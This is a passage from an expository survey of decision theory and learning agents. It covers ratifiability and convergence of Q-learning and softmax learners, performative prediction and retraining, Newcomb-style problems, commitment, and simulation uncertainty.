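Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and two related methods give accurate estimates in the limit if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the agent tries every action infinitely often, and its learning rates are suitable. They prove this for agents that store a separate estimate for each situation and action. The main theorem also covers agents that use a neural network, but only if the network's estimates converge to the true values.

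### When the agent explores less

An agent that stops trying some actions may never discover that they are better. Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent can converge only to a weakly ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate for the actions it keeps taking. A policy is weakly ratifiable if, in each situation, all the actions it gives positive probability have the same value under Q_π, even if an action it never takes has a higher value.

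Any policy that always takes the same action in a given situation passes this test, because there is no other action to compare it with. An agent that no longer tries taking both boxes can therefore settle on one-boxing and earn 10. But in Death in Damascus, always staying in Damascus is also weakly ratifiable, even though the agent dies every time.

The weaker condition can still rule out good policies. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent takes action 1 with probability *p* and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 pays 1 − 100(*p* − ½)², and action 2 always pays 1 less. The best policy is to take action 1 with probability 0.505, which earns about 0.50 on average. Since the two actions never have equal values, no mixture of them is weakly ratifiable. A learner that converges must end up taking action 1 every time, which earns −24, or action 2 every time, which earns −25.

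### Why learning may never settle

A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the original Death in Damascus, where only an even mixture is ratifiable, an epsilon-greedy agent that keeps exploring cannot converge, because it always gives one city nearly all the probability. Death goes to whichever city the agent favours, so the agent eventually learns to favour the other.

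A softmax agent can mix actions, but it may still fail to settle on a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues designed a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is to take each action one third of the time. If the actions are arranged in a circle, each action's reward is the probability of the next one, plus a bonus that the agent gets only when all three probabilities are above one quarter. Close to the even mixture, the bonus is roughly five times the action's own probability. If the agent takes one action slightly too often, that action becomes more rewarding, and the agent takes it more often still. Once any probability falls to one quarter, the bonus disappears. The best action is then the one before whichever action the agent takes most, so the agent cycles through the actions.

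They prove that the policy almost surely never converges if the agent keeps exploring, uses the same learning rate for every action, and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences between its estimates. A softmax agent meets the last condition when its temperature falls to zero.

### Experiments with softmax agents

In practice, softmax agents often converge if their temperature falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested this with the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, where dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and it is also optimal. The temperature after *n* steps was 1/*n*^*c*, so it fell faster when *c* was larger. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of *c* that is a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55.

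Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. Aleppo is worth 6.67 to an agent following the ratifiable policy but only 5 to one that always goes there, so this threshold separates the two. Agents that cooled slowly converged reliably. The success rate had a kink at *c* = 0.5, which appeared consistently enough that they concluded it was not an artefact. Agents that cool too fast presumably stop trying Damascus after a few bad results and settle on always going to Aleppo, which is weakly but not strongly ratifiable.

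Slow cooling does not seem to help in Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors. The agent plays against an opponent that draws its moves from the same policy, and it gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move one third of the time. Suppose the agent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each.

| Move | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average reward |
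|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | −2.7 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | −2.6 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −3.7 |

Paper is now best, but rock is nearly as good and scissors is much worse. The agent therefore cuts back on scissors rather than rock, which takes it further from the even mixture. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that slowly cooling softmax agents never converge in this game. Five simulated runs supported the conjecture.

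The agent may lose nothing by failing to converge here. The even mixture averages −3, the worst result of any policy, while an agent that always plays the same move always draws and gets 0.

### What an unsettled learner does most of the time

Even if an agent keeps changing its policy, the share of the time it spends on each action may converge. Bell and colleagues studied this for agents that, like epsilon-greedy ones with falling ε, almost always take the action with the highest estimate. Their results cover problems with a single situation and impose three conditions on the long-run shares:

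- All actions with a positive share must have the same U_X(X), the value of an action when the agent is sure to take it.
- If more than one action has a positive share, then for each such action X, some other action Y must have U_X(Y) at least as high as U_X(X). Otherwise the agent could stay with X forever.
- An action whose share falls to zero, although the agent keeps trying it at ordinary times, must either look no better than some action with a positive share when the agent is taking that action, or be worse than those actions once the agent takes it regularly.

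These conditions allow an agent to keep switching between actions forever. For example, an epsilon-greedy agent in Newcomb's problem might value each action at the average reward it has received from that action so far. Suppose it has taken one box for a long time and values this at 10. When it explores by taking both, it gets 15. A few such results raise its estimate for taking both above 10, so it switches. The forecaster then leaves the opaque box empty, the agent gets 5, its estimate for taking both falls below 10, and it switches back. On average, it takes both boxes by choice about once for every time it does so by exploring. As exploration becomes rarer, the agent takes one box almost all the time and its average reward approaches 10, but its policy never converges to one-boxing because it never stops switching.

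An identical agent that begins by taking both boxes gets 5 for doing so and usually gets nothing when it tries taking one, so it keeps taking both. The agent's early experience determines which of the two patterns it falls into.

The shares may not converge either. Bell and colleagues believe, again without proof, that they do not converge for epsilon-greedy agents in Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors. In five runs with ε fixed at 0.01, the agents went through increasingly long phases of playing mostly one move.

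### Learning methods outside the theorems

Bell and colleagues leave open what happens with other kinds of learner. Model-based methods learn how the environment works and use that to plan. Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's action probabilities directly, in whatever direction seems to raise its average reward.

What a policy-gradient agent learns in Newcomb's problem depends on how it calculates the gradient of its average reward. If it takes one box with probability *q*, its average reward is 5 + 5*q*, so the gradient with respect to *q* is 5. But the usual calculation multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's current reward and treats the rewards as fixed, although they depend on *q*. This gives 10*q* − (5 + 10*q*) = −5, so an agent that uses it learns to take both boxes.

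Learning about whole policies would avoid this. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values directly to policies end up with the best policy they consider. They also mention neural networks that predict a policy's reward from the policy itself, but are unsure how practical these are.

### Retraining a predictive model

A similar problem arises for companies that use machine learning to make predictions. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of predictions that influence what they predict. Its central case is retraining, in which a company repeatedly replaces its model with the one that best fits the data produced while the last model was in use.

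Write L(θ, φ) for the average loss of model φ on the data that result from using model θ. Lower losses are better. A model θ is performatively stable if

L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, φ) for every alternative φ,

and performatively optimal if

L(θ, θ) ≤ L(φ, φ) for every alternative φ.

Stability holds the world's response fixed, as ratifiability does, and optimality lets it change with the model. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged.

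Suppose a model is a single number θ, its loss is −*z*θ + θ²/2, and using it makes the mean of *z* equal to 1 + 0.2θ. For example, θ could be the quantity of goods a shop keeps in stock, *z* the profit on each unit, and θ²/2 the cost of storage. The mean profit per unit rises with θ because a well-stocked shop attracts customers who pay more. If the mean of *z* is held fixed, the average loss is lowest when θ equals that mean, so retraining replaces θ with 1 + 0.2θ.

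| Model in use | Mean of *z* that results | Average loss | Best model for these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.700 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.24 | −0.768 | 1.24 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.781 | 1.25 |
| 1.67 | 1.33 | −0.833 | 1.33 |

Retraining approaches 1.25, the only stable point. Substituting 1 + 0.2θ for *z* before minimising gives an average loss of −θ + 0.3θ², so the optimum is θ = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A shop that started there and retrained would move to 1.33, the best stock level for its data. Further retraining would take it towards 1.25, with a higher loss at every step.

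Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1.

Sensitivity is the most the distribution of the data can shift per unit of change in the model. Smoothness is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the model or the data, and curvature is the least the slope can rise per unit of change in the model. For the shop, the slope is θ − *z*, so smoothness and curvature are both 1. If changing the stock shifts every value of *z* equally, sensitivity is 0.2, and each round of retraining removes 80% of the remaining error. If the mean of *z* were 1 + 1.2θ instead, retraining that started at 0 would move to 1, then 2.2, then 3.64, and never settle.

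Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples showing that no part of the condition can be relaxed in general. They also simulated a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model while applicants adjust some of their details to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly.

They also limit how far apart stable and optimal points can be. The distance is at most twice the sensitivity times the loss's maximum rate of change with respect to the data, divided by the curvature. The two points are therefore close when predictions have little influence. If the shop can stock at most 2 units, the limit is 0.8 and the actual distance is 0.42.

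### Mixing several models

The condition on sensitivity fails when people act on a cut-off. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention public schools in Wisconsin, which often step in to help when a student's predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level, so the student's actual chance jumps at that point. With jumps like this, there may be no stable model. Even when one exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

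Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by choosing at random among several models. They use "no-regret" algorithms, whose average regret per round approaches zero. Regret is the total loss of the models an algorithm has used, minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. The algorithm's own models produced that data, so this is also the comparison that stability requires. A company that picks at random from all the models the algorithm has used therefore has a nearly stable mixture, however people respond to predictions.

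Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the man will be there with probability at least one half, and otherwise goes to Aleppo. No policy is ratifiable against this Death when dying in Aleppo is worth 5, but the same approach still works in a sense. Suppose the man stays in Damascus with probability 0.5 on one third of occasions and 0.499 on the rest, and Death knows which policy he is using each time. Death is then in Damascus one third of the time. If that frequency stayed fixed, always staying and always leaving would both average 6.67. The man's mixture of the two policies averages almost exactly the same.

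Ratifiability requires more than this. A man who knows he is using the first policy today also knows Death is in Damascus, so he has a reason to go to Aleppo. The mixture is stable only in the sense that no single alternative would have done better over all the occasions combined.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) connects this idea with the older one by proving that a stable mixture can be converted into a single stable model when the conditions for retraining to converge hold.

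### When policies change the environment

Debmalya Mandal and colleagues extended this framework to reinforcement learning in 2023. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from using it, with that environment held fixed. Any policy that is strongly ratifiable in every situation meets this condition.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether mixing policies always works here too. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture produces. It is locally stable, roughly, if no small change would do better. A single policy is locally stable if the average reward has no upward slope in any available direction when the environment is held fixed. A policy-gradient agent that uses the usual calculation can therefore settle on such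 a policy.

Mandal proves that a simple algorithm always approaches a locally stable mixture, even if the environment responds abruptly, but that a globally stable one may not exist. In the counterexample, an agent must survive a series of stages to get a reward. At each stage, one of its two actions is safe and the other is risky. The environment makes the same action risky at every stage, whichever is worse for the agent's policy.

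Suppose there are ten stages and the agent survives a risky action 60% of the time. The agent switches at random between two nearly even policies that lean slightly towards opposite actions, so each action is the safe one half the time. It has about an 80% chance of surviving each stage and an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of surviving all ten. Changing what it does at a single stage would not help on average. But an agent that took the same action at every stage would be certain to survive half the time and would almost never survive otherwise, so its overall chance of survival would be about 50%. Mandal proves that every mixture in this example leaves a gap of this kind. The gap is small if policies can change the environment's transitions only slightly, even if they greatly affect its rewards.

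*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks directly for the optimal policy. Chen and Huang point out that earlier algorithms in this field all look for stable policies, which can be worse than the optimum by a fixed amount. Their algorithm tries out slightly different policies and compares the rewards, so its estimate of the slope includes the environment's response. In Newcomb's problem, this slope would be +5 rather than −5. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm reaches a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time if the environment responds smoothly, the agent visits every situation often enough, and a reward for randomising outweighs the effect of the environment's response.

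### Evaluating whole policies by their worst case

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that also compares whole policies. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses cannot include an exact description of the world. An infra-Bayesian agent need not assign probabilities to all of its uncertainty. It can judge a policy by its expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis, whereas a Bayesian agent averages over its hypotheses.

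In the program, a policy's value under each hypothesis is λE[*f*] + *b*, where E[*f*] is the expected reward, λ is a weight and *b* is a fixed amount. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent adds the reward it expected from those events to *b*. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. At each step, the agent goes through a list of policies, including random ones, and finds each policy's lowest value across the hypotheses. It chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest, draws an action from it, and updates its hypotheses.

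Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on a Newcomb's problem with 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. The forecaster reads the agent's policy and has an accuracy between 50%, which is pure guessing, and 100%. The expected rewards are:

| Forecaster's accuracy | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 55% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 |

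In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 55% and one box when it was above. It also found the optimal policies in Death in Damascus, including the asymmetric version, and in Bell and colleagues' coordination game.

These results do not show that the agent can learn to take one box, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the full table of rewards and the forecaster's accuracy. Since it knew both, it also had no worse hypothesis to guard against. The agent succeeds because it takes the forecaster's response into account when it evaluates each policy, and an agent that maximised ordinary expected reward over policies would make the same choices.

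The worst-case rule made a difference in a separate test without a forecaster. The agent chose repeatedly between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%, but it didn't know which was better. In risky worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent started out only 1% confident of this, it suffered such a loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution reduced its total reward. It typically fell short of the best possible total by about 40, compared with only 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate starting beliefs.

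The program can handle only problems with a single situation, a few hypotheses and finitely many outcomes. It cannot yet plan a sequence of decisions, as a self-driving car must do on any journey.

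## Can unratifiable policies be ruled out when the forecast shapes the incentives?

An agent that compares whole policies, as in the infra-Bayesian program, may choose one that fails the ratifiability test. When it is time to act, the agent may notice that another action would do better, since the forecast no longer depends on what it does. Some philosophers conclude that a rational agent should not consider such policies at all. But one of them may do better than any policy that passes the test.

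### Three boxes and a choice of policy

Pruss's three-box game shows how much can depend on this. If the player has to choose a single box and the forecaster is always right, only box C passes the test, and it pays $1. Now let the player randomise. The forecaster knows her probabilities but can't foresee her draw, so he makes a draw of his own with the same probabilities and fills the boxes accordingly. If she takes A with probability *q* and B otherwise, then A is worth 100*q* + 150(1 − *q*), or 150 − 50*q*, and B is worth 140*q* + 90(1 − *q*), or 90 + 50*q*. Her policy earns the average of the two, weighted by how often she takes each:

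*q*(150 − 50*q*) + (1 − *q*)(90 + 50*q*) = 90 + 110*q* − 100*q*².

| Policy | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Average earned | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | $100 | $140 | $0 | $100 | No |
| Always B | $150 | $90 | $0 | $90 | No |
| A 55% of the time, otherwise B | $122.50 | $117.50 | $0 | $120.25 | No |
| A 60% of the time, otherwise B | $120 | $120 | $0 | $120 | Yes |
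| Always C | $0 | $0 | $1 | $1 | Yes |

The best policy is to take A 55% of the time. It fails the ratifiability test because, when it is predicted, A is worth $5 more than B, but the player still takes B 45% of the time. Taking A 60% of the time passes because the two boxes are then worth the same, but this policy earns 25 cents less.

The two policies differ because taking A less often has two effects, and the ratifiability test counts only the first. The player gives up any advantage A has over B, and she also changes what the forecaster expects. At 60%, A has no advantage, so she gives up nothing by taking it less often. She gains from the change in the forecast, because she averages $126 when the forecaster expects B and only $116 when he expects A. At 55% the effects cancel, because A pays $5 more than B and a forecast of B is worth $5 more to her than a forecast of A.

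Leaving out unratifiable policies costs this player 25 cents if she takes the 60% mixture. But always taking C also passes the test, as does a policy of taking C more than 99% of the time, which earns 99 cents. In Newcomb's problem, the only policy that passes earns $999,000 less than the best one. The test can therefore exclude the policy that earns the most and keep one that earns almost nothing.

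### The case for exclusion

Suppose the player adopts the 55% policy and knows that the forecaster has prepared for it. Her draw comes up B. The forecaster has already filled the boxes, and she can work out that A is worth $5 more, so she takes A. She would do the same every time, so she isn't following the 55% policy. A forecaster who understands how she thinks won't predict that she follows it. He won't predict that she always takes A either, because she would respond to that forecast by taking B. On this argument, the $120.25 was never available to her, so she loses nothing by ignoring it.

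Skyrms's result about self-knowledge supports the argument, since an agent that can foresee its own choice in the way he describes gives every unratifiable option a probability of zero. He also proves that the act an agent settles on has the highest causal expected utility when the agent performs it, provided that the act remains ratifiable throughout the last stretch of deliberation and the agent's beliefs about the world given each act change smoothly.

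Schwarz recounts that in the early 1980s many philosophers added ratifiability to causal decision theory (CDT) as a constraint, because choosing an option can provide relevant information. This reason for ruling out unratifiable policies does not depend on a perfect forecaster.

These arguments assume that the agent will switch whenever another action looks better with the forecast held fixed. A player who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), or who just obeys her draws, does not switch, and a forecaster can correctly predict that she will take A 55% of the time. Skyrms's results describe agents that maximise causal expected utility, but don't show that such agents do well. His guarantee of safety also applies to box C. A player who settles on C will find the other two boxes empty when she opens it.

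Ruling out unratifiable policies also fails as a way to predict behaviour when no policy is ratifiable. Skyrms imagines a "mean demon" who fines people for doing what he predicted, 50 for one act and 100 for the other. If nobody can randomise, neither act is ratifiable, so, as in Death in Damascus, no agent can have the self-knowledge that Skyrms's result requires. If an agent knows everything except how it would break a tie, its beliefs are consistent only if it gives the act with the fine of 50 a probability of two thirds, which makes the two acts equally good. Skyrms observes that this agent knows it will maximise expected utility only in the sense that it knows it will do something.

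### What the forecaster examines, and when

Whether anyone can collect the $120.25 depends on how the forecaster makes his forecast. Suppose a designer writes a program to play the three-box game, the forecaster reads the program and fills the boxes, and the program then runs as written. As with the self-driving cars, the choice of policy causes the forecast, so even a designer who follows CDT would write in the 55% policy. A's $5 advantage doesn't affect what the program does, because the program never compares the boxes.

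Suppose the program re-evaluates its options just before it acts. If the forecaster has read only the policy that the designer installed, the program takes A every time and averages $122.50, which is more than any policy earns when the forecaster predicts it correctly. But a forecaster who reads the whole program predicts the switch. The designer can then choose only among policies that the program would still follow after re-evaluating. The best of these is the 60% mixture, which earns 25 cents less than the best policy she could choose without re-evaluation. In Newcomb's problem, the same restriction reduces the designer's earnings by $999,000.

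The forecast may also come before anyone chooses a policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a forecaster who predicts people's choices from their DNA at birth. Committing to one box later in life has no influence on that forecast, so CDT recommends against it. CDT would recommend the commitment only to someone who could choose before the birth and so determine the genes. The policy CDT recommends in advance therefore depends on how early the choice is made. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues define the optimal policy evidentially, as the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent follows it.

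An agent can also avoid the problem by changing what it takes itself to be choosing. *Decision theory*, an essay about how agents might represent their options, describes an agent that chooses its own "innards". The agent reasons that a one-boxer's innards would cause a forecaster who scanned its brain to put the million in the box, so it takes one box. The innards do come before the prediction and cause it, but the scan is already over when the agent deliberates. The agent succeeds by treating its earlier innards as still open to choice, and an ordinary causal decision theorist would say they aren't.

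If the forecaster has to announce which box he expects the player to take, the need to be accurate rules out A and B. If he announces A, she takes B and gets $140. If he announces B, she takes A and gets $150. He can be right only by announcing C, and she then takes C and gets $1. Here she has no better policy to regret, provided that she always responds to the announcement by taking the box that pays most.

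### What commitment adds

Even an agent that chooses before the forecaster looks may be unable to adopt the best policy. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner reliably detects whether she has the intention. If she does, she is paid hours before she is due to drink, and she may keep the money even if she changes her mind.

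She knows that by the afternoon, drinking will only make her ill for a day. If she plans at midnight to change her mind the next day, she doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will show this. Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for acting. She has excellent reasons to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so she can't form the intention just by deciding to. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that philosophers widely, though not universally, agree with him about ordinary rational agents.

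The policy of drinking fails the ratifiability test in the same way that one-boxing does. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, a person who intends to drink and does ends up $990,000 better off, while someone without the intention gets nothing. Yet whatever the scan showed, not drinking is $10,000 better than drinking. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the scan happens after the person considers the offer, so choosing the policy would cause the payment. She still can't choose it, because she can foresee that she will have no reason to carry it out.

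Binding herself to drink would solve the problem, but the billionaire's contract forbids it. Kavka's examples are promising someone who would never release her, signing an agreement to give all her assets to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, and hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Each would give her a reason to drink when the time came, so drinking would become ratifiable. The contract also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the terms of the offer.

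Such an arrangement only needs to outweigh what the agent would gain by departing from the policy. A one-boxer needs a penalty of more than $1,000 for taking the second box. The three-box player needs a penalty of more than $5 for taking A when she draws B, and she never pays it if it deters her.

David Gauthier held that a rational person doesn't need penalties. He argued that someone who has sincerely formed the intention to drink should go on to do so, because the rational act is the best one compatible with her commitment. Kavka allows that a promise to oneself would help a person who took pride in never breaking such promises. But he regards such people as strange, and most people know they aren't like that, which a scanner would also detect.

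Economists use the Stackelberg game to model the value of commitment. One player, the leader, commits to a policy. The other, the follower, sees the policy and makes the best response. Suppose a manufacturer of self-driving cars is the leader and a human driver is the follower. In each cell below, the first number is the manufacturer's value and the second is the driver's. The values are illustrative.

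| | Driver cuts in | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car gives way | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Car holds its course | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The manufacturer gets 1 more if its car gives way, whatever the driver does. If the manufacturer can't commit, the driver expects the car to give way and cuts in, and the manufacturer gets 2. If it commits its cars to holding their course, the driver waits and the manufacturer gets 3. It can do better still by committing them to hold their course slightly more than half the time, which is just enough to make the driver wait. The manufacturer then averages almost 3.5, although on any single occasion it would do better if the car gave way.

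Skyrms credits a 1988 article by Walliser with connecting EDT's rule to this kind of equilibrium. Like a Stackelberg leader, an agent that follows EDT includes the other side's response when it evaluates each option. The leader's commitment causes that response, but an agent following EDT reasons the same way even if the response came first. Causal decision theorists object to this reasoning when the choice can't affect the response.

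### The argument from riches

One-boxers think a rational agent shouldn't have to hire a hitman to become a millionaire, since people who take one box get rich without binding themselves to anything. In Gallow's dialogue, the two-boxer Chloe replies with the story of Fred, who played a version of the game with transparent boxes. Fred could see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, and took only the million. Erica, the one-boxer, agrees that Fred was wrong to leave the $1,000, although he ended up richer than she did in that game, where her left-hand box was empty.

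Erica answers that Fred knew his box was full and she knew hers was empty, so they faced different choices. Wealth is a test of rationality only among people who face the same choice. Chloe then asks her to imagine that the forecaster pays the million into the player's bank account the day before. Refusing the extra $1,000 would add nothing to the account. Imagining many rounds doesn't help either, since the forecaster could make all his predictions before the first round, and leaving the thousands behind would then not bring Erica her millions in any round.

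A game with two envelopes is a harder case for Chloe. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the forecaster expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The forecaster is right 90% of the time. Erica always takes Y and gets $20. Chloe's final view, which is the same as the graded rule when there are two options, tells her to take X because it falls short of the alternative by less. A player who takes X expects $10 but could have had $20 from Y, a shortfall of $10. A player who takes Y gets $20 but could have expected $90 from X, a shortfall of $70. An earlier proposal of Chloe's, which matches Skyrms's model of deliberation, has her take X seven eighths of the time. Gallow calculates that she would then average $11.25, still well below $20.

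Chloe replies that her rounds offered no more than $20 on average, and that she wasted less of what was available than Erica did. This is consistent with what she says about Newcomb's problem. But it doesn't support excluding unratifiable options, because neither envelope is ratifiable and she has to take one of them. Her reply is also most persuasive when the opportunities were fixed independently of how she chooses. The manufacturer of a self-driving car can't make the same reply about drivers who cut in, because the way its cars behave affects whether drivers do so.

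### Testing acts or testing theories

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that the two sides describe different experiments. In one, the experimenter varies the act and holds everything else fixed, including the forecast, so taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. In the other, the experimenter varies the decision theory that people use and lets an accurate forecaster respond. People whose theory recommends one box then usually get $1 million, while people whose theory recommends both usually get $1,000. Greene prefers the second experiment. He accepts that false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can stop people from getting what they want, but finds it odd to count rationality as another obstacle.

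Two-boxers sometimes say that the forecaster rewards irrationality. Greene replies that the forecaster rewards anyone he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. A prize for being an evidential decision theorist would be a different game, and would not show how good the theory was.

Success in this sense doesn't always favour EDT. If both boxes are transparent, people who follow EDT take both whatever they see. An accurate forecaster knows this and leaves the first box empty. Followers of the most successful theory would leave the $1,000 even with the million in plain sight, so Fred acted correctly by Greene's standard. In the Smoking Lesion, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, neither a person's act nor her decision theory affects the lesion. If she follows a theory that rules out smoking, she gives up the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer. In the unequal version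 of Death in Damascus, nearly everyone dies whatever theory they use, so followers of the best theory go to the more pleasant city.

Defenders of CDT can accept all these results but deny that they settle what it is rational to do. The toxin puzzle shows that good reasons for having a disposition need not be reasons for acting on it. Greene accepts that taking both boxes is the more effective act, so the disagreement is about whether rationality belongs to acts or to the theories that produce them. A designer choosing a program can affect the forecast and should care about the second experiment. Someone who has just learned about the boxes can change only her act, unless she is already disposed to treat the choice differently.

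### More than one standard of rational choice

The argument so far assumes that one measure determines which option is rational in every problem. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, calls this assumption monism and rejects it. He begins with an agent who must choose one of three boxes. The middle box contains $9. One of the other two contains $10 and the other is empty, but she doesn't know which. She should take the middle box, although she knows that another box contains more.

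Spencer and Wells reach a similar verdict about the Frustrator game in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. In their version, the agent can take $40 or one of two boxes that always hold $100 between them, so the $40 is never the best option and never ratifiable. They think she should still take it. But in Newcomb's problem, she can tell that both boxes together contain more than one, even without knowing how much is in either. They think this is why she should take both, and they reject the usual principle that one should never choose an act if, in every case, some other act would do better.

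Spencer uses these judgements to prove that no measure can be right in every case if it scores each option independently of the others. His proof uses a version of the game in which a player points to a black or white box with either hand. The forecaster is right 90% of the time about one hand and 50% of the time about the other, and the player gets an extra $5 for using the more predictable hand. Spencer thinks the player may use the less predictable hand, even though it pays $5 less for the same box wherever the money is. If someone removes the black box, the player has no reason to accept the smaller payment and must use the more predictable hand. Removing the black box doesn't change the score of either way of pointing to the white one, so no such measure can give both answers. This applies to both EDT and CDT.

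The proof does not apply to every rule that excludes unratifiable options, because whether an option is ratifiable depends on what the alternatives are. Spencer describes one such rule, V-ratificationism, under which the agent takes the ratifiable option that EDT ranks highest, or the option that EDT ranks highest overall if none is ratifiable. In the three-box game, a player who follows this rule and can't randomise must take C and its $1. If she can randomise without the forecaster foreseeing the draw, she takes the 60% mixture and its $120. Harper's rule ranks the ratifiable options by the agent's present credences, so even a player who can randomise this way could end up with C if she started out nearly certain that she would take it.

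Spencer instead proposes using, in each problem, the best measure that can guide the agent there. He still requires a permissible option to maximise that measure stably. But a pluralist of this kind has no reason to rule out, in every problem, all unratifiable options.

### Agents that might be the forecast

Whatever they conclude, these philosophers usually assume that an agent facing the boxes knows the forecast is over. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know this. If the forecaster predicts by running a simulation of the agent, the agent may not be able to tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Suppose it gives each possibility a credence of one half in Newcomb's problem. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the forecaster to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. On average, one-boxing is better by

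0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The agent therefore takes one box under CDT. This assumes that a simulated agent cares about what the real agent receives, as it does in Cooper and colleagues' model, where utility depends only on how the whole process ends.

The same uncertainty changes which policies are ratifiable in the three-box game. Suppose the forecaster runs the player once and prepares for the box she takes. Under the optimal policy of 55%, a real player gains $5 by taking A instead of B. But a simulated player who takes A makes the forecaster expect A, and the real player then averages $118 instead of $123. If the player is equally likely to be real or simulated, the two effects cancel, so the optimal policy is ratifiable. The 60% mixture no longer is, because a real player is indifferent and a simulated one would do $10 better by taking B. Always taking C is still ratifiable,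 because a player who expects to take C on the other occasion gains nothing by taking a different box on this one.

The probability an agent should assign to being a simulation is controversial. Suppose the forecaster in Newcomb's problem tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the box at random, and if it lands tails, he simulates the agent, so he is 75% accurate overall. Taking one box earns an average of $750,000 and taking both earns $251,000. On one view, the agent should think heads and tails equally likely, which leaves a one-quarter chance of being the simulation. Another view, Generalised Thirding, weights each position by the average number of agents in it. That average is one half for each of the three positions (real after heads, real after tails and simulated after tails), so the chance of being simulated is one third. The agent takes one box on either view, but Cooper and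 colleagues' general result relies on the second.

Suppose everything that depends on the agent's policy changes smoothly with it. Then, for an agent with suitable beliefs about where it might be, a policy is ratifiable if and only if the average reward has no upward slope towards any action. The optimal policy always meets this condition, but worse policies may too.

An example with twins shows how much worse. Dorothea and Theodora are playing a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. In effect, she runs three simulations of Dorothea each time, and follows the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea gets 2 if she defects, plus 3 if Theodora's cooperation counts. With six simulations and one real Dorothea, she thinks that she has a 6/7 chance of being simulated. Three of her policies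 are ratifiable:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst. Uncertainty about being simulated therefore allows a CDT agent to keep to the optimal policy, but does not ensure that the agent will find it.

Cooper and colleagues show that even if the forecaster runs no real simulations, the agent can form beliefs that treat him as if he did, as long as his response has a slope at every policy. If his response is continuous but has kinks, simulations can still approximate it, and some sequence of policies that are ratifiable in the approximations approaches the optimal ones. But if his response can jump, they prove that no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always make the optimal policy ratifiable. Being reasonable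 here requires only that the agent give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, expect the copy to be likelier to do whatever the agent does, and give no credence to situations that could not arise under its policy.

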